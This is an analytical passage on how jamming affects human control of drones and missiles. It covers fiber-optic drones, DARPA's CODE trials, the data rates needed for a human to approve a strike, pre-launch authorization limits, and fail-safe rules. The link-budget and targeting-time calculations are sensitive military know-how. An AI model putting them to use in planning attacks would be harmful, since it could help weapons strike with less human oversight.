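A Chinese company now sells 70, 80 and 100 kilometer reels of optical fiber in Russia, Safronov reported in November in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026). A bigger spool makes the drone slower and less agile and leaves less room for explosives, so these sales don't show that anyone can fly a useful attack at 100 kilometers. Russia has also put fiber-optic cables on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, and used it more often in November 2026, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

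The cost of fiber has become a serious weakness. Good fiber rose from about $4 per kilometer in the spring of 2026 to almost $30 in November, according to the Serbian newspaper Politika. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that prices rose tenfold for a Ukrainian drone company, partly because data centers need the same cable. At Politika's prices, 20 kilometers of fiber went from about $80 to almost $600, roughly twice the price of a $300 machine-vision module that finishes the attack by itself. A cable shortage could therefore push armies toward autonomy even where a cable would work.

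The supply of fiber is also uncertain. Safronov cites a report that China sent Russia more than 500,000 kilometers of fiber in August 2025, enough for 25,000 drones with 20 kilometers each. The United States couldn't count on Chinese fiber in a war with China.

### DARPA's program for poor links

DARPA started Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) in 2014 to develop software that would let one person direct a group of existing drones over a poor link. At the time, most drones needed their own pilot and sensor operator. The plan had three phases with a combined budget of about $54 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014).

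DARPA's *CODE* describes drones meant to share data by mesh radio, divide up the work and recommend actions, which a supervisor "would approve or disapprove". DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) describes the prototype controls. The supervisor could circle some drones on a screen, name them Group 1 and tell them to search part of the map. The software divided the area among them and gave their old tasks to the remaining drones. Depending on rules set before the mission, it then carried out the new plan at once or waited for approval.

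Those rules determine whether a human still makes the decision. In a May 2016 CODE video that Scharre describes, a group of drones reports with 90 percent confidence that it has found an SA-12 air-defense system and sends a photograph and a strike plan. A hospital is just outside the area of expected damage. The supervisor approves the strike by clicking "Yes". In another CODE video, one team diverts to an important target that appeared unexpectedly, and the supervisor only watches but can intervene.

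The flight tests grew in three steps:

- **China Lake, California (Phase 2).** Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each flew two real aircraft with four simulated ones. The drones navigated without GPS, changed formation, and found and engaged ground targets, according to GovCon Wire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software (DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018)).
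- **Yuma, Arizona, 2018.** Over three weeks, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft faced simulated air defenses, and testers cut communications and GPS for long periods. A human commander gave the objectives. When the links failed, the drones went on to engage both planned and unexpected targets, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).
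- **Yuma, February 2019.** Six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones made four runs against virtual targets and threats. DARPA (2019) reported that they met their objectives even without communications or GPS. The Navy's aviation command then took over the software.

These tests are fair evidence that a small group of drones can divide up a mission over a poor link, but weak evidence that the drones can choose the right target. DARPA's announcements give no count of targets missed or wrongly attacked, and because the targets in the last test were virtual, the drones did not have to distinguish a real launcher from a real truck on camera. The test aircraft also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind.

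With CODE, DARPA was also partly demonstrating how drones could operate without a human supervisor. In the 2018 test, they carried on "without live human direction".

### How little data a decision needs

DARPA told CODE's developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second of bandwidth back to the commander, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. Scharre calculates that this is enough to send a picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes every two or three seconds. The picture is fuzzy, but an untrained person can recognize a truck or a military vehicle in it.

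Slower links also withstand more jamming because each bit gets more energy. If the radio keeps using the same band, cutting the data rate to a fortieth lets the receiver tolerate about 40 times as much jamming, a gain of 16 dB.

The earlier jamming example shows how much this helps. The operator and the drone each transmit with 1 watt, 10 kilometers apart, and a 100-watt jammer is 5 kilometers beyond the drone. Suppose live video needs 2 megabits per second, steering needs 10 kilobits per second, and both links tolerate jamming 10 dB stronger than the signal. The supervisor's reply is 200 bits, enough for a target number, a yes or no, and a code that proves who sent it.

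| Message | Data rate | Time to send | Jamming it tolerates | Jamming at the receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video to the operator | 2,000 kbit/s | Continuous | 10 dB | 16 dB | Fails |
| One 15-kilobyte picture to the operator | 50 kbit/s | 2.4 seconds | 26 dB | 16 dB | Works |
| Steering commands to the drone | 10 kbit/s | Continuous | 10 dB | 26 dB | Fails |
| Yes or no to the drone | 0.1 kbit/s | 2 seconds | 30 dB | 26 dB | Works |

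A person couldn't pilot the drone over this link but could still decide whether it attacks. If the drone flies straight at the jammer, the pilot can no longer steer it after 3.6 kilometers, but a message approving or refusing the attack still gets through at 11.4 kilometers. Between those two points, the autopilot flies the drone.

If the supervisor looks at the picture for about 5 seconds, the whole exchange takes roughly 10. A drone at 100 kilometers per hour flies 280 meters in that time and can circle while it waits. A missile at 900 kilometers per hour covers 2.5 kilometers, so it would have to send its picture early.

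Experts at an Army conference in 2020 were skeptical of this kind of approval. One called the wait for a human "an eternity at machine speed". Breaking Defense added that a person needs at least one clear picture, and often video, to approve a lethal strike. The speed objection is convincing for missile defense but much less so for a drone that has followed a truck for ten minutes.

The objection that a picture may show too little is harder to answer. An image clear enough to show a truck may not show whether it is a missile launcher or a fuel truck, and a still image can't show which way people are walking. Three pictures taken a few seconds apart would help and take about 7 seconds to send. But the supervisor would still see only what the software selected to photograph, and wouldn't know about a hospital outside the frame unless it was marked on a map.

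### Approval before launch and aborting without contact

A commander who approves an attack before launch doesn't need a link to the weapon afterward. The commander names a target and sets an area and a time, as Pentagon rules already require in general terms. Scharre describes a promotional video for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in which a person authorizes attacks on a particular cruiser and destroyer that a satellite has located.

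Having a person approve a specific target before launch works at any range the weapon can fly and adds almost nothing to its cost, but the person has only the information available at launch. That is usually enough for a bridge. For a ship, the commander could make the approval expire before the search area grows to include many bystanders. If there is one other ship for every 200 square nautical miles, the area that a 30-knot warship could have reached contains one bystander on average after 16 minutes. This takes about 50 minutes with a tenth as many ships and 5 minutes with ten times as many. These times are measured from when a sensor last located the ship, not from launch.

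The strictest option is to have the weapon abort whenever it loses contact. A person can then stop the attack at any point, but the opponent can also stop it by jamming the link. If jamming interrupts 30 percent of attacks, a force needs about 1.4 times as many weapons to complete the same number of attacks. If it interrupts 90 percent, the force needs ten times as many. An army might accept that increase for $1,000 drones but not for long-range missiles.

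Designers can also combine the two: a weapon that loses contact may finish an attack approved within the past few minutes but must abort if the approval is older. The opponent then can't easily stop every attack by jamming at the last moment, and the weapon can't act on an hour-old decision.

### Where the options run out

These options all fail together only when four conditions hold at once: the target moves, so an early approval goes out of date; it is too far away for a cable or a nearby crew; either jamming blocks even a 200-bit message or the relays are gone; and the commander can't wait for another chance. The main examples are warships far out at sea and mobile missile launchers deep inside enemy territory.

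Even then, how long a weapon is out of contact matters more than whether it loses contact at all. Suppose a missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour gets a fresh position for a 30-knot ship just before entering the jammed area. If that area covers the last 100 kilometers, the missile is out of contact for under 7 minutes. The ship can move about 3 nautical miles in that time, and in the moderately busy water described above, the search area contains 0.17 bystanders on average. If the jamming covers 600 kilometers, the missile is out of contact for 40 minutes and the average rises to more than 6. Better links that shorten this time therefore reduce the risk even when they can't remove the jamming. They don't help if no sensor can find the ship.

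There appears to be no public estimate of how many attacks would fall into this remainder. In Ukraine it is probably small, because most drone attacks happen within reach of a cable, a relay or a pilot who can mark the target before the link fails. It would be larger in a war over Taiwan, where distances are longer and satellites are vulnerable. Even there it might be a minority of strikes, since airfields, ports and fixed radars don't move, but the launchers and ships in the remainder could be among the targets commanders most wanted to hit.

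Mobile launchers would be the hardest targets to approve in advance. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometers after 10 minutes, on roads it shares with ordinary trucks, so approval given before the attacking missile is fired is of little use unless it is fired from close by.

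## What loss of contact does to human-machine teams

Robert Work wanted people and machines to fight as a team, which requires them to exchange information during the task. His fifth building block is weapons prepared for jamming that stops this exchange. Once the exchange stops, people can only rely on what they planned before launch and study the result afterward.

Paul Scharre calls combat by a human-machine team "centaur warfighting", after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. He used the phrase as the title of a 2016 law journal article and of a chapter in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his report for CNAS. His model is C-RAM, the system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software marks off the sky around friendly aircraft so that the gun won't fire there. An operator then checks that the target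 is a rocket or mortar round and authorizes the shot. The software follows aircraft more precisely than a person could, while the operator can react to situations the designers didn't foresee. The operator and the system are on the same base, so an enemy can't easily jam the link between them.

Scharre borrowed the idea of the centaur from chess, where Garry Kasparov began promoting teams of humans and computers in 1998. The comparison is weaker now because chess programs play so well that a human partner adds almost nothing. Scharre noted that humans already added nothing when they had less than a minute per move, and he expected computers to extend that advantage to slower games. Jamming creates a different problem because the human may have plenty of time and useful information but no way to send it to the machine.

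Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, expect the roles in human-machine teams to reverse, with artificial intelligence directing groups of human soldiers. Jamming would break up such teams too, since the machine would need a communications link to give orders.

### Essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can play in an attack. An essential operator performs a task the weapon needs to function, such as steering it. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, given what else it may damage. A fail-safe watches the attack and stops or changes it if the weapon malfunctions or the situation is no longer what the crew expected.

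His example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On April 17, 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130 at the reported position of a mobile radar in Serbia. The weapons officer steered it by hand, using the picture from an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred meters away. The tape later showed a church and nothing anyone could identify as a radar.

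The officer was playing all three roles at once. If jamming had cut the link 15 seconds before impact, and the weapon could finish the attack by itself, as many weapons now can, it wouldn't have needed an essential operator. Software would have done the steering, perhaps more accurately than the officer, but it would have steered the weapon into the church.

Only part of the moral judgment would have remained. Before takeoff, the crew could decide that a radar was worth attacking and a church was not. That decision would have been right but would have made no difference, because they thought the radar was there. An officer can turn such judgments into instructions, for example to abort if another vessel is within a kilometer of the target, but these work only if the officer has anticipated the danger and the weapon can detect it.

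Sari (2026) divides the law-of-war duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and establishing which particular object is the target, and argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. A crew attacking a chosen ship can do most of the verification before launch, though the missile must still establish that the ship it finds is the chosen one. If the crew instead order an attack on any ship of a certain type, they have no actual ship to assess yet.

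A human who loses contact with a weapon can no longer act as its fail-safe. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a human fail-safe as "structurally absent" when communications are denied. The loss matters even though people often perform the role badly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. People were involved in both decisions, and Scharre partly blames their unwarranted trust in the system. But they could also halt the batteries once they realized something was wrong, and he thinks this prevented many more losses.

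Engineers can replace some of this protection with automatic limits. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out why. A force could do something similar by firing four missiles from a planned salvo of 20 and waiting to see what they hit. If all the missiles shared a fault, only four would go astray. But a well-defended warship might easily shoot down four, which is why an attacker would want all 20 to arrive together.

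### A ceasefire ten minutes after launch

Suppose a destroyer's crew fires a missile at an enemy warship 450 kilometers away, a 30-minute flight. The commander has identified the warship and has good reason to think no civilian vessels are nearby. Jamming cuts the missile's link a minute after launch. Ten minutes into the flight, the two governments agree to a ceasefire that takes effect immediately. Ten minutes later, a ferry comes alongside the warship to evacuate wounded sailors.

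A missile with a good camera might detect the ferry, and its designers could program it to turn away. The ceasefire is harder to handle because the warship looks exactly as it did before, so better target recognition would not help. The missile would have to receive a message. Better software can therefore make up for some of the lost human supervision when the physical scene changes, but not when the political situation does.

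Scharre groups the possible rules for uncrewed vehicles that lose contact into three types. Under a "fail-safe" rule, the vehicle may attack only targets that a person has already authorized. A "fail-dangerous" rule also lets it use limited lethal force in self-defense, and a "fail-deadly" rule lets it attack new targets. In the ceasefire example, even the fail-safe rule allows the missile to hit the warship, because the commander authorized that target before the fighting stopped. Under a fail-dangerous rule, an uncrewed aircraft that hadn't heard of the ceasefire might also shoot at a fighter sent to escort it out of the area.

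Commanders can prepare for a ceasefire they know about in advance. If it begins at noon, they must fire any missile with a half-hour flight by 11:30. A munition that can search for six hours must launch by 6:00, unless its crew set a shorter time limit. A sudden ceasefire is more dangerous, and so is a secret negotiation that the commander's superiors don't want to disturb.

The strike could also restart the war. The warship's government would see a missile hit 20 minutes after the ceasefire began and have to decide whether it was an accident or a betrayal. The attackers could call to say it was an accident, but they would say the same if they had planned it. Scharre describes a similar problem in 1983, when a faulty Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Soviet leaders could have asked Washington over the hotline whether it had fired, but would have had little reason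 to believe the answer.

During the Cold War, the US Air Force partly solved this problem for its nuclear bombers. Bombers launched on warning would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber that lost contact would therefore go home, whereas a missile that needs a recall order would continue its attack. The bomber rule would have saved the warship in the example. However, it also allows jamming to stop an attack, which may be acceptable during tense negotiations but not in the middle of a battle.

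### What autonomy adds to a cruise missile

Militaries have long used missiles that they can't recall. The Exocets fired off the Falklands had no link to the pilots who launched them, and early Tomahawks had none to their ships. Tomahawks that entered service in 2004 have a satellite link that lets controllers redirect them to another target. If an opponent jams that link, the crew have no more control than they had over the older missiles. Scharre classes cruise missiles as fail-safe because they attack only what a person authorized. The lack of a recall is therefore an objection to autonomous weapons in particular only if autonomy makes it more dangerous.

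It often does, because a weapon that searches for targets may stay in the air longer and threaten a larger area. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that there is one other ship for every 200 square nautical miles, as in the earlier examples, and that these ships cross the area at 15 knots in random directions. The average number that come within a distance *r* of a given point during a time *t* is:

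2 × r × 15 × t / 200

where *r* is in nautical miles and *t* is in hours. The table gives the chance that at least one new ship arrives after launch:

| Area | Half an hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile of a chosen target | 7% | 59% |
| Within 10 nautical miles of the center of a search area | 53% | Nearly 100% |

An ordinary cruise missile is near the top left of the table, and a munition that searches for hours is at the bottom right. During a six-hour search, nine new ships would arrive on average. The seeker from the earlier example accepts 2 percent of the bystanders it examines, so these arrivals would lead to about 0.18 false acceptances per weapon, even if the area had been empty at launch. The half-hour flight to a chosen target would lead to about 0.0015 false acceptances. An autonomous missile with a short flight and a small search area would be much closer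 to the cruise missile, so a commander can judge its risk better from its time and area limits than from the word "autonomous".

After a mistake, a crew that can't recall a missile aimed at a particular building can still warn people to leave it. But if the missile is searching for a type of ship, the crew doesn't know which ship is in danger and can only warn everyone in the area.

A missile destroys itself when it hits something, but an uncrewed aircraft with several weapons could repeat its mistake. Scharre warns that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon might keep attacking its own side until it ran out of ammunition.

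### Judgment before launch as a form of control

Those who regard advance judgment as real control believe the important decisions come before a weapon is activated. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on military policy, thinks the rules for using autonomous weapons should concentrate on how people shape a mission instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation. Under his framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, operators answer for the missions they authorize. Work reaches much the same result by treating activation itself as the human decision.

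Research on civilian casualties gives this position some support. CNA (2018), a research organization that analyzes military operations, drew on recent battlefield experience to argue that a narrow focus on the final trigger pull will not protect civilians adequately. In the Belgrade bombing, for example, a person who controlled only the last step would not have known that the databases were wrong. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that human oversight corrects fewer errors in a crisis, when people must decide quickly with incomplete information.

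Both arguments show that a person at the end of the process is an unreliable safeguard, but removing that person could still do harm. The F-15E officer took nine seconds to correct a mistake that the earlier steps had missed.

Human Rights Watch argues that control includes both a mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The Pentagon's 2023 directive dropped several references to "control". An official told a briefing that this was partly because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment". The difference is important when a weapon is out of contact, because a commander can exercise judgment and then lose all ability to act on a better one. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons.

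The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also thinks that the law requires a minimum level of human control, but it gives more weight to circumstances. Its 2018 paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, treats limits on time and area as key factors and the type of target as perhaps the most important one, because the ethical concerns are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. By those standards, a half-hour attack on a warship in empty ocean is much easier to accept than a drone that hunts soldiers in a town. In 2021, the ICRC went further and recommended that the rules for autonomous weapons also ensure effective human supervision and timely deactivation. A weapon that nobody can reach would not meet that requirement, however tightly its crew had limited it.

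Judgment before launch should count as control when the commander can predict fairly well what the weapon will encounter and what it will do. Short flights and small areas make the encounters easier to predict, but more capable software may make the weapon's behavior harder to predict. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the test pilot Greg Search (2026) describes flying with the Air Force's new uncrewed jets as a change from pilot to "something like a dog handler". Conventional aircraft follow a fixed set of actions when they lose contact, so their crews know what to expect, whereas the new software may do something correct that the crew did not expect.

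*Search* recommends that the Air Force teach operators to judge surprises on their merits instead of treating them as faults. It also proposes a manual that would express risk as a probability, based on how hard a task is for the machine. Judging surprises this way makes sense for a pilot who can watch the jet, and the idea comes from only one pilot's cockpit experience. But if the jet is out of contact, nobody can judge a surprise until it is over. A commander may therefore have good reason to prefer a less inventive machine for missions where jamming is likely.

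### Experiments with slow and narrow links

Jamming may also leave a link working but slow, and experiments suggest that people must change what they do as the delay grows. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware had people move a cursor onto targets while a computer delayed the cursor's response. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, people took 64 percent longer than with almost no delay, and their error rate more than tripled.

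With longer delays, people stop steering continuously. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell had people operate a mechanical hand with delays of up to about three seconds. The operators made a small movement, waited to see the result, then made another. This works for a hand on a table, but a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour travels 83 meters during a three-second wait.

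Supervisors who give a machine goals instead of steering it can cope better with a poor link. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), Walker and colleagues had people direct a simulated group of robots searching for targets. Delay made the operators less successful, but a display that predicted the robots' current state helped remove the effect. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (2012), Nunnually and colleagues varied how much information reached the operator. People did badly with the least information, but did well with either a summary of the group's state or full data on every robot. A team can apparently work over a poor link if its designers choose carefully what to send.

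The effect of losing contact also depends on how many weapons each operator supervises. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to urgent targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles, even though the link worked throughout. Jamming could make this worse by leaving a queue of missiles that need decisions when contact returns. If 16 missiles regained contact together and each decision took 10 seconds, the last missile would wait 160 seconds for its decision and, at 900 kilometers per hour, would fly 40 kilometers in that time.

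These were simulations and simple laboratory tasks, so the numbers won't carry over directly to combat. A weapon that is completely out of contact also depends on how well its crew foresaw, before launch, the events that would have made them stop it, but these experiments only measured how people manage with a bad link.

### The military value of a tether

A military has selfish reasons, as well as ethical ones, to stay in contact with its weapons. In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, an opinion article distributed by Real Clear Wire, Schwencke (2026) describes the preference for a human who supervises and can intervene as "more than a normative one".

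A working link lets the crew use their weapons more efficiently. If the first four missiles of a 20-missile salvo sink the target, the crew can redirect the other 16. Without the link, those missiles may hit the wreck or search for a ship that has already sunk.

A communications link also protects friendly forces. The Defense Science Board counted potential encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions. If a weapon had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in each encounter, which Scharre points out might sound safe, two million encounters would produce 200 attacks. An operator who could switch the weapon off after the first few mistakes would prevent most of them.

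Scharre thinks deliberately cutting the link to keep hackers out would be "a strange choice", because the crew could not regain control. His argument is good for an aircraft that stays up for hours with several weapons on board, but much less convincing for a $1,000 drone ten seconds from a tank, where a link could save little and the pilot's transmissions might draw artillery fire onto the crew.
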